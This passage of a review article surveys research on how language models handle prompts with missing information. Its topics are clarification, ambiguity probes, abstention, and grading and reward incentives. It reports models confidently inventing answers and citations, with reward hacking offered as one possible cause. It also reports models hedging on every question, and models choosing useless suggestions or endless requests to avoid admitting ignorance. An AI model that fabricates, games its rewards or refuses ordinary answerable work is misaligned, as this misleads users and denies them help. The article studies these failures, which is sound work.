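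Some of the gain may also come from repairing bad answer keys. For the question in the paper's title, the key gives Manchester City, while GPT-4o answered Leicester City. The Championship is the second tier of English soccer, and Manchester City plays in the tier above it, so GPT-4o's answer was arguably more sensible. Another question treats Mendelssohn's "The Wedding March" and Wagner's "Here Comes the Bride" as the same piece. The key gives Mendelssohn, while Gemini answered Wagner. In such cases, a rewrite that steers a model toward the key will raise the score, even though the original problem was a mistake in the test rather than a detail the user left out.

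The two experiments also used different kinds of incomplete questions. Sadi and colleagues removed the most important part of clear questions, whereas the rewriting experiment started with questions that people had actually written with gaps in them. The rewriting experiment is closer to ordinary use, but its gains are inflated for the reasons above. Both experiments suggest that a good part of what looks like ignorance in a model is due to information missing from the prompt.

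### Requirements that a prompt leaves unstated

A factual question is usually missing one piece of information. A company that builds a travel assistant has many requirements for every answer, and its prompt will mention only some of them. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to the requirements left out.

The researchers collected 60 requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code. The travel requirements included pointing out visa rules and warning about weather that might affect the trip. The researchers then wrote prompts that each stated ten of a task's 20 requirements. Every requirement appeared in some prompts and not in others, so they could compare how well answers met it when it was stated and when it was left out.

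Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the prompt didn't state it. The effect varied widely. In 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, but the largest drop was 93.1 points. Format requirements, such as opening with a summary, were the easiest to guess, and the models met 70.7% of them without being told to. They met 22.9% of conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations, as the weather warning does. A developer who tests the assistant on a few sunny destinations may never notice that the warning is missing.

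Developers seem to predict poorly which requirements they need to write down. The models met 65.2% of the requirements from developers' existing prompts even when the prompt left those requirements out.

Models also meet unstated requirements less consistently than stated ones. The success rate for unstated requirements varied more than twice as much between prompts. When a model was replaced with another version from the same family, the success rate fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim. A developer whose prompt had never asked for skimmable text would have had no reason to test for it.

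Stating every requirement doesn't solve the problem either, because models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. When a prompt stated one requirement, the models followed it 98.7% of the time. When it stated 19, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% and Llama's to 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but the models also failed to follow others that had no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 percentage points. Yang and colleagues used a program to search for the requirements worth stating, which raised Llama's average by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

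These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists of requirements better. The choice of requirements is also subjective, since the team kept any that at least one of three annotators considered important. The finding of instability will probably last longer, because it comes from differences in models' default behavior, which will keep changing with each release.

### Well-sourced reports on a different question

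An answer that leaves out a visa warning is incomplete, even if everything in it is true. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, published in October 2026, studies a similar loss in deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations.

The study took its missing details from real use. Three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science spent two weeks asking an agent, DR Tulu, about their own work. When a report wasn't what they wanted, they reworded the question and tried again. This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions, and in 176 of them the final question contained information that the first had lacked. Two of the authors coded what the researchers had added:

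- **Scope**, such as a time period, place or group of patients, in 45% of the 176 pairs.
- **Terminology**, meaning the precise technical name for something, in 37%.
- **Preferences** about the answer, such as which criteria to compare, in 33%.

About a fifth of the pairs had more than one kind of addition. All the pairs come from questions that failed at first, so they show what people leave out when an omission causes a failure, but not how often people leave things out in general.

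The study then used a language model to remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests, and the results were checked by hand. As a further check, the same method was applied to the researchers' final questions, and GPT-4o tried to tell the machine-made versions from the real first attempts. It was right 58% and 54% of the time in two rounds, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

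Three agents answered both the complete and shortened questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every report by how well it met the need expressed in the complete question. These are the average scores out of 100 on ResearchQA, the largest of the tests.

| Agent | Complete | No preferences | No scope | Vague terms | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 79.1 | 69.4 | 61.5 | 56.5 | 29.4 |
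| GPT-5.4 with tools | 61.0 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 21.5 |
| Tongyi-DR | 84.0 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 33.4 |

Only 27 of the ResearchQA questions contained a preference to remove, so that column is the least certain. Across the three tests, taking out everything lowered the agents' scores by 26% to 65%. The losses were smallest on ScholarQA-Bench, where missing scope or vague terms alone made no significant difference to GPT-5.4's scores.

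Part of GPT-5.4's drop in score may come from asking for clarification, which it did in 18.1% of its ResearchQA runs when all three kinds of detail were missing. A reply that only asks a question presumably scores close to zero against a list of things the report should cover, even though it may be what the user needs.

Leaving out details did not significantly change how often citations supported the claims attached to them. When all the details were missing, the share of supporting citations went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. Even with a complete question, about half of DR Tulu's citations failed the check. The paper's conclusion that underspecification does not lead to more hallucination goes a little further than its evidence, because the check covered only claims that had a citation.

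In one example, the complete question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot, to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. DR Tulu's report covered that situation and scored 0.83 out of 1. When the question no longer mentioned tonsils, the report was mostly about patients coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score fell to 0.42. Nothing in the example suggests that the second report was false.

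The agents' search terms suggest how this happens. When details were missing, fewer of the words in their searches came from the user's question. More of the words appeared nowhere in the context and probably came from knowledge learned in training. The searches also found more new documents, but the agents did not use them more when choosing what to search for next.

### Stated assumptions and unnoticed gaps

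Most runs showed no sign that the agent had noticed anything missing. When an agent did notice, it usually stated an assumption and went ahead. In three of the four conditions, runs with a stated assumption lost more of their score than runs in which the agent ignored the gap.

This doesn't mean that stating an assumption makes a report worse. The paper suggests that agents overlook mild gaps, where the likely meaning is easy to guess, and state an assumption when the question is really unclear. If so, the two groups of runs started with different problems, which is also the flaw in comparing vague questions with clear ones. A fair test would have the agent answer the same question both with and without stating its assumption.

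The grading also gave no credit for the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that the user can see it. A doctor who meant something else and reads "I have assumed that you mean bleeding from the lungs" knows within seconds that the report is about the wrong patients.

### Which omissions do the most harm

When a prompt leaves out information, a model can give a false answer or a true answer to the wrong question, and the same reply can be either, depending on what the user meant. If a model answers "Of which tribe was this chief?" with "Lakota", that is true of Sitting Bull and false of Geronimo. Sadi and colleagues would have marked it wrong, so their error rate probably includes some true statements about the wrong person. A medicine dose based on a guessed weight is different because the question is about one particular child, and if the guess is far off, the dose is wrong for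 that child.

A true answer to the wrong question is harder to catch than a false answer. A fact-checker could confirm every citation in the report on tranexamic acid and still not notice that it covered the wrong use of the drug. Only someone who knows what the user wanted can notice this, and even the user may miss it if they are new to the subject and don't realize that treatment after a tonsillectomy differs from treatment for bleeding in the lungs.

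In both cases, the damage depends on how far the model's guess is from what the user meant. When *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema with methotrexate, DR Tulu's report still got full marks because it discussed severe cases anyway. In another question, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.84 when "sodium hydroxide" became "a base" and "zeolite" became "a mineral adsorbent". But replacing the name of a fungus, *Duddingtonia flagrans*, with "a fungus" cut a score from 0.75 to 0.25, because the report went on to discuss other fungi.

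Answers worsen most when the prompt leaves out details that a model wouldn't guess, such as who or what the question is about, the situation it applies to, and any requirement that matters only in special cases. Leaving out format preferences usually matters less, because a model's default is often close to what people want.

Facts about the user can be especially hard to guess. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected health and money advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using questions that said nothing about the person asking. Another model, o3, then rated the safety of each reply twice, once for a generic user and once with a profile of a particular user. For users in secure circumstances, o3 rated the replies at least as safe with the profile as without it. For the most vulnerable users, such as people with heavy debts, a chronic illness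 and little support, the rating fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") without the profile to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it. The study didn't systematically check o3's ratings against those of human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Adding up to five facts about the user to each question didn't fully close the gap between the two ratings.

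## Whether models notice that information is missing

When a model gives a dose for a child whose weight isn't in the prompt, it may have failed to detect that the weight was missing, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because telling a model to ask for missing information only helps if the model can detect that something is missing.

Researchers test separately whether a model recognizes that information is missing and whether it acts on that recognition. To test recognition, they ask the model to judge whether a request is clear and complete, or they look for signs of the gap in the model's internal activations as it reads the request. To test action, they send the same request as a user would and count the replies that ask for the missing information, decline to answer, or state an assumption.

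### Judging a question and answering it

Su and Cardie ran both tests on ten models, using 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous. In the recognition test, the prompt explained what makes a question ambiguous and told the model to label each question as ambiguous or not. In the action test, the models had to answer the questions, and another model sorted the replies. The table shows six of the ten models. Only the runs in its last column added retrieved Wikipedia passages to the prompt.

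| Model | Ambiguous questions labeled ambiguous | Clear questions labeled ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about | Ambiguous questions it asked about, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
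| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Eight of the ten models recognized between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, but no model asked about more than 5% of them, a pattern Su and Cardie call "knowing but not showing".

The models also labeled many clear questions ambiguous, so their correct labels are only weak evidence that they recognized ambiguity. Qwen2.5 14B labeled clear questions ambiguous almost as often as it did ambiguous ones, so its label did little to distinguish the two. Annotators may have overlooked a second reading in some of the clear questions, but GPT-4o also gave the label to about 65% of the questions that people had rewritten specifically to leave only one reading.

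GPT-4, by contrast, rarely called any question ambiguous, so it recognized only 15% of the ambiguous ones, by far the lowest share. Even so, it separated the two groups a little better than Qwen2.5 14B. Claude Sonnet separated them best, with a gap of 24 points.

The models rarely asked for clarification, and when they did, they did not target the ambiguous questions well. Claude Haiku asked most often, but without passages it asked for clarification on 5.4% of the clear questions and 4.9% of the ambiguous ones.

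Passages made the models ask even less often. Su and Cardie suggest that models take the passages as a sign that the question has an answer. GPT-4o called fewer questions ambiguous when it had passages, which fits this explanation. But the drop was larger for clear questions (26 points) than for ambiguous ones (18 points), so it became better at telling them apart. The gap between the two groups widened in nine of the ten models. Passages therefore seem to have made the models somewhat better at recognizing ambiguity but less likely to ask about it.

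The study probably understates how often a current assistant asks for clarification. Its prompt told the models to answer, which discourages asking, and the models are old. The newest OpenAI model is GPT-4.1, and the text describes the Claude models as version 3.5, although one table lists version 4.5. It is also hard to notice that information is missing from AmbigQA questions. When a question was clearly missing its subject, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?", the models that Sadi and colleagues tested asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time.

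Models also notice some kinds of ambiguity more readily than others. When they explained why a question was ambiguous, they mentioned people or things with the same name more often than human annotators did, and scope less often. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is ambiguous in scope, because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle.

### Whether the documents are enough

A narrower version of the problem is whether the documents a system retrieves contain enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, and the only document says he lives in Paris. The document is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. If it also says he took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it is sufficient.

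This check doesn't need the correct answer, so a model can do it while a system is running. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. Joren and colleagues then used it to sort the questions in three standard collections. In one, Musique, the supplied documents were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

The models tested were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 27B. When the documents lacked the information needed to answer, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined, although Claude declined more often than Gemini and GPT-4o did. Giving the models documents also made them decline less often. Claude declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, a drop so large that the prompt probably contributed to it.

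But when the models answered from insufficient documents, they were still right 35% to 62% of the time. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the documents supplied part of it and training supplied the rest. A few correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. The definition of sufficiency covers only what is in the documents, so a question can fail the check even when the model has enough information to answer it.

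A system that declined to answer whenever the documents fell short would therefore lose many right answers. Joren and colleagues instead decided when to decline by combining the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence. With the same share of questions answered, this raised the accuracy of those answers by more than 10% in the best case, Gemma on the HotpotQA collection, but made no difference for Gemma on Musique.

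A false document can also pass the check, since the answer only has to be plausible. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small open models on the same questions with different passages. In one condition, the passages were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. In another, one passage supported a wrong answer because a program had swapped a name, date or number. For example, the program replaced the singer Tami Lynn's name with Anne Archer's in a passage about Lynn. Setiawan prompted the models to answer only from the passages and to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information.

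The models answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing, but an average of 41.6% when given the altered passage, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted detail. Telling the models to first consider whether they had enough information lowered the average only to 37.8%.

Setiawan counts every answer to an altered passage as a failure. That is harsh when the model was told to use only the passages and nothing in them looks wrong. The models also couldn't have relied much on memory, because they got only 12% of these questions right without passages. The near-perfect result when the answer was missing is better evidence of whether models notice gaps. It is encouraging that even small models can detect that a passage lacks an answer when the prompt tells them to check.

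The system needed a second source to catch the altered passages. In one version, the model also answered from memory, and the system abstained if a confident answer from memory disagreed with the passages. The share of questions it answered fell to 13.3% when the passages were misleading, but also fell from 79.3% to 33.4% when the passages were good.

### Comparing several answers

A model's answers can reveal a gap without the model being asked about it. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, it can run the same question many times and measure how much the answers disagree. A common measure is entropy,

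H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of runs that gave answer i. If ten runs of "Who played Annie?" give one actress five times, another three times and a third twice, H is about 1.5 bits. If all ten agree, it is zero.

According to *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), Cole and colleagues found in 2023 that this kind of diversity signaled ambiguity better than the probability of the answer or the model's own check of it. The signal has two weaknesses. A model that doesn't know who won an obscure bicycle race may also produce ten different names, although the question is clear. And a model that always assumes a four-year-old weighs sixteen kilos will give the same dose every time, so its answers won't show that the weight is missing.

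Sampling interpretations of the question instead of answers partly avoids both problems. The model writes several specific versions of the question, such as one for each film of *Annie*, and answers each one. If the answers differ, the missing detail matters. The same method can work for a missing fact such as a patient's weight, if the model computes the dose for fourteen, sixteen and twenty kilos. But the model must first identify weight as the missing fact, and the test was supposed to find out whether it can do that.

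Sampling is also expensive. For one of their confidence measures, Joren and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and had the model judge five times whether an answer was correct. That many calls to the commercial models would have cost too much, so they used a cheaper method for those.

### Signals inside the model

Reading a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token, needs only one pass over the question. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from these numbers whether a question is ambiguous or unanswerable. Zhang and colleagues averaged the activations over a question's tokens at one layer to get a single list, h. Their probe then computes

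P(ambiguous) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where training on 800 labeled questions sets the weights w and the constant b. In three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probes classified 91% to 97% of new questions correctly. Probes that used only one number from the list, or three in Llama 3.1 8B, did almost as well.

Changing those few numbers also changed the replies. Altering three numbers in Llama made it decline or ask for clarification 52% of the time on ambiguous AmbigQA questions it had previously answered directly. Altering one number in Gemma 7B had the same effect only 13.2% of the time.

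Part of the probes' accuracy may come from how the clear questions were made. Each was made by adding a detail, such as "in Russia", to an ambiguous question, so a probe could score well partly by detecting longer or more detailed wording. The probes did classify 89% to 98.5% of 1,000 mostly clear quiz questions as clear, but quiz questions tend to be detailed too.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) ran stricter controls on six newer open models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Two of their collections pair each answerable question with an almost identical unanswerable one. On these pairs, a classifier given only the words did no better than chance, while the probes still worked, so the signal there doesn't come from wording alone.

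The probes were measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen unanswerable question higher than a randomly chosen answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained and tested on the same collection averaged 0.94 to 0.98. Probes trained on one set of math problems with missing information scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another set. When probes were transferred between math problems and passages that lacked an answer, they scored 0.17 to 0.94, depending on the model, the layer and the collections. This makes it doubtful that models have one general signal for missing information.

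The researchers then used the probes to make four of the models decline. They counted a reply as correct if it declined an unanswerable question or gave the right answer to an answerable one.

| Method | Correct replies, range over four models |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 32–43% |
| Probe decides when to decline | 52–61% |
| One-line instruction to abstain | 58–66% |

The instruction worked better than the probe in all four models. The probe's errors came mostly from its cutoff, which had been set on other collections. In the two models examined more closely, the probe declined 94% to 99% of the math questions and none of the passage questions. It still usually ranked the questions within a collection better than chance.

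Probes trained on single questions did worse on conversations. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which the user reveals the facts of a task one message at a time. In 74% to 98% of them, these probes predicted that the model had enough information before it did, usually by one or two messages. Probes trained on conversations did much better, but no better than a classifier that used only the words of the user's messages.

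### Recognition that doesn't lead to refusal

If the signal is there, something must keep it from changing the answer. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) studied this with math and code questions that have no valid answer. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but models sometimes say it is 0. These questions are impossible rather than incomplete, so the results apply only indirectly to missing facts.

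Du and Hu compared the activations of eleven open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on impossible and answerable questions. They removed from the activations the main ways in which answerable questions differ from each other, then took the average difference between the two groups to get a direction in activation space. The alignment of a new question's activations with this direction predicted whether the question was impossible, with an average AUROC of 0.94. Versions of the models without chat training already had this signal.

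Earlier work had identified another direction, r, that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. Du and Hu measured the angle between the two:

cos(d, r) = (d · r) / (|d| |r|)

The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.087, so the signal for an impossible question has little connection to the mechanism for refusing harmful requests. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the two kinds of prompt have little in common. Du and Hu therefore made a second comparison, with a direction that separates the impossible questions a model treated as invalid from those it answered anyway. The cosine was 0.40, a partial match.

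They also added d to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model was writing. In Mistral 7B, this switched the model between answering and pointing out a problem more often than a random change of the same size did, by 33 to 44 percentage points. The three other models tested gave weaker or less consistent results, and in some of them larger changes made the text incoherent.

Du and Hu conclude that the models have the information they need but fail to pass it on to the part that would decline. The evidence is good for Mistral and suggestive for the others, but it is weak for missing facts. The four models almost never declined on their own when a passage lacked the answer, so Du and Hu couldn't test the effect of removing the signal. Adding the signal to answerable passage questions had an effect of only 4 to 24 points.

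*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) provides more direct evidence from models that write out their reasoning before answering. Such a model may recognize while reasoning that a question lacks information, but still give a definite answer. The recognition appears in the written reasoning, so researchers don't need to infer it from activations.

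### Missing facts in legal questions

Most of the tests so far require only a yes or no answer to whether something is missing. A lawyer also has to know what is missing. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, gives an example from a test of this skill. A goat has injured two farmhands, and the model has to point out that the facts don't include which state's law applies or who owns the goat.

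*InsufficiencyBench* (2026) tests the same skill with 202 legal questions: 58 base questions and 144 versions with something missing. The missing facts fall into eight categories, and practicing attorneys annotated the questions, which cover 24 US jurisdictions. The score is F2, which combines precision (P), the share of the gaps a model names that are real, with recall (R), the share of the real gaps that it names:

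F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The formula gives more weight to recall, because overlooking a missing fact is usually worse than listing one that isn't needed. If a question has two gaps and a model lists ten, including both real ones, its precision is 0.2 but its F2 is 0.56. None of the ten frontier models scored above 0.46 overall. Median recall was 0.44, so a typical model overlooked more than half of what was missing.

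Some of the models hedged on every question, including the complete ones, and others made up the missing fact without saying so. No model both qualified its answers to the incomplete questions and answered the complete ones directly. Even recent models are therefore weak at recognizing when a legal question is missing information. Pushing them harder to ask would not fix this, because a model that hedges on everything would probably ask about everything.

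Other legal tests measure what models tell the user. In *LexPilot* (2026), a test built on Chinese civil cases, three advanced models told people that essential details were missing only 4.2% to 7.3% of the time. They predicted the verdict outright in 34.4% to 41.3% of cases. *DLawBench* (2026) scores the model's final memo separately from its follow-up questions. GLM-5.1 scored 0.766 for mentioning the relevant facts in the memo and 0.360 for asking about the case, so a model can write a memo that looks thorough after a poor interview.

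*When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions and offered "insufficient information" as a choice. Most models still usually picked one of the wrong options. But the description of the patient was unchanged, and a doctor might well reply "none of these". The result shows that models tend to choose from the listed options, and is weak evidence of whether they would notice a missing symptom or test result.

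### Asking for a better picture

Missing information can also be visual. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy et al., 2026) tested 22 models with pictures that don't show enough to identify an object, such as an object behind a pile of blocks, a blurred photo or the first stroke of a drawing. The model could name the object, say that it didn't know, or suggest something that would help, such as moving the blocks. If the suggestion was valid, the model got a new picture and another turn.

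The models named the object correctly 79.8% of the time when given a clear picture, but succeeded only about 17% of the time when they had to ask for one. The difference was largest for objects behind blocks, where the rates were 98.3% and 8.2%. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test, never succeeded with the blocks. Its overall score was 24.8%, but that includes 93.6% on a set of well-known photos, which it identified without asking, possibly because it had seen them in training. Without that set, its average is about 13%.

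Some small, older models made more suggestions than the large ones. To test whether these models had noticed the problem, De Min and colleagues replaced the valid suggestions with useless ones, such as rewinding the video when the picture was a drawing. Models that had rarely made suggestions mostly stopped choosing them. The models that had made more kept choosing them, so they had been avoiding "I don't know" rather than looking for a better view. One picked the useless suggestions more often than the valid ones (49% against 37%).

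Hinting to the models that a suggestion might help, such as moving whatever was in the way, raised average accuracy by 8.3 points to 25.8%. But in 16% of cases, the models kept asking for new pictures until they ran out of turns, without naming the object. These runs would have looked like an improvement if the models had been scored on how often they asked.

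## Why models answer instead of asking

Models can often label a question as ambiguous when prompted to check, but they seldom ask the user to clarify it. Researchers have attributed this to how tests grade answers, how people rate replies, training on problems that always have a solution, and mechanisms inside the model. These explanations overlap, and they range from those supported by training experiments to conjecture.

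### Grading that gives no credit for a question

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know or asked where the user had seen the letters, which could stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain.

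Models answer instead of asking partly because they first learn to imitate text, which leads them to make up facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but the researchers argue that the usual grading discourages this.

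Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including a question. A guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 points on average, so it beats asking. So does a guess with a 1% chance. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess that is right with probability p is worth

p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If a wrong answer costs 3 points, guessing pays only above 75% confidence, and the 30% guess is worth −1.8.

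Few tests penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real users out of ten. Under its instructions, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4, and a fair answer containing invented facts would score 5 or 6.

Such grading can make a more careful model look worse. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. When both models were prompted to guess, GPT-5-mini was right slightly more often (21.8% against 20.2%), so its lower score had come from declining to answer rather than from knowing less.

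They also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered twice, and declined if its two answers disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score if errors cost 1 | Same score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

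The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy and raised every score that charged for errors. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

The arithmetic is sound, but the claim that test scores shape how models behave is an inference. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the work as "entirely theoretical", and the safeguard experiment involved no model training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that tests don't directly cause invented answers, although they encourage guessing.

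This pressure also doesn't always make models guess. The scores in the table imply that Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro about 1%, although their developers face much the same leaderboards. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though declining questions lowered its accuracy. Sadi and colleagues inferred from the grading account that models would usually guess when a question's subject was missing. The models did usually guess, but they asked or declined about a third of the time.

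Overconfidence is also part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues also put the scoring rule in the prompt. When the penalty for an error was equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question. A model that overestimates how likely it is to be right will guess too often, even when the grading is fair and it knows the rules.

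### Changing the reward during training

Better evidence comes from experiments that change what training rewards. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained small models by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's replies and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1. "I don't know" also scored −1 under a two-way rule, but 0 under a three-way rule. The table shows averages over four question collections for Llama 3.1 8B, without retrieved documents.

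| Further training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Copying correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

The two-way rule raised accuracy and stopped the model from declining to answer, but the answers it gave were no more reliable. The model writes several replies to the same question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know", both score −1 under the two-way rule, so training favors neither. If the group also contains a right answer, "I don't know" falls below the average and becomes less likely. The two-way rule therefore never makes declining more likely. Under the three-way rule, "I don't know" scores 0 in the first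 group and the wrong answer scores −1, so training reinforces declining.

*KARL* (2026) reports the same pattern with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else. The rate of declining to answer fell to zero early in training, while accuracy kept rising. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) instead rewarded an admission of uncertainty as highly as a right answer. Qwen3-8B, which had rarely declined, then declined 55.2% of the questions in one collection. It could have earned the full reward by declining every question, but the training also favored small changes in behavior, and the simplest such change was to keep giving the answers it was confident about.

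So the reward used in training can produce silent guessing, at least in small models answering short factual questions. We can't tell from this how much it explains the behavior of commercial models, because their training involves many other rewards.

Changing the reward isn't a sure fix. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the three-way rule sets the threshold for guessing at 50% confidence. That is far too low for a child's medicine dose. *KARL* also describes an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, so the model can learn to decline everything before it finds any right answers. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents its results on such failures as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

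A reward also can't reinforce something a model never does. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a small Granite model went from almost never saying "I don't know" on medical multiple-choice questions to always saying it, as the reward for doing so rose from −0.5 to 0.3. The same approach failed on open-ended questions because the model said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it. Training models to ask clarifying questions may be difficult for the same reason, since many models almost never ask them.

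In all of these experiments, models learned to decline. When errors are penalized, asking a question scores better than a bad guess but no better than refusing, because both score 0. To favor asking over refusing, a test has to provide a reply to the model's question and grade the answer that follows.

The theory also leaves out some mistakes that arise because the prompt lacks information. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Their definition of an error depends only on the prompt and the reply, so it doesn't cover this mistake. They suggest extending the theory to include "hidden context". The theory would need the same extension to cover a child's unstated weight.

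### Ratings of single replies

Developers also train chatbots on human preferences. People compare replies to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the chatbot toward replies that the second model scores highly. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) conjectures that this method undervalues replies that ask questions.

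Their example is a user who asks whether an outfit is appropriate for an event. "Yes, it is!" looks like a complete answer, while "What are you wearing and what is the dress code?" only helps the user a turn later, after the rater has scored it. A rater might give the first reply 5 out of 10 and the second 3, even if the second would have led to advice worth 9. Rating replies by the conversation that follows would address this. A separate problem is that the rater doesn't know what the user had in mind, so a confident wrong guess may look fine.

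Herlihy and colleagues found that GPT-4 mostly answered directly, even when a request lacked critical information. It hedged and asked questions somewhat more often when more was missing. These results fit their conjecture and the grading account equally well. They didn't train models on different kinds of ratings to see which led the models to ask. Su and Cardie also suggest that models detect ambiguity but learn not to show it when showing it doesn't earn a high reward, but they don't test this.

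Shaikh and colleagues, who compared GPT-3.5 with teachers and emotional supporters, also found that training on the preference data then in use made models produce fewer of the moves people use to establish understanding, such as clarification requests and acknowledgments. This is experimental evidence that preference data can make models check less, but it doesn't show why. The single-reply explanation is one possibility. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives another, that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

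The cause is hard to establish, as a recent study of invented citations shows. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models at different stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant and 56.7% after it. Naboulsi also built a preference model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether they existed. It preferred the trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

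But Naboulsi had predicted before the experiment that the increase would be largest where inventing a citation was most tempting, and it wasn't. Rewards may still be the cause, but the model could also simply be following instructions by supplying sources when a user asks for them. This could also explain why models answer when facts are missing. If a parent asks for a dose, a model trained to follow instructions gives one.

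### Problems that always have an answer

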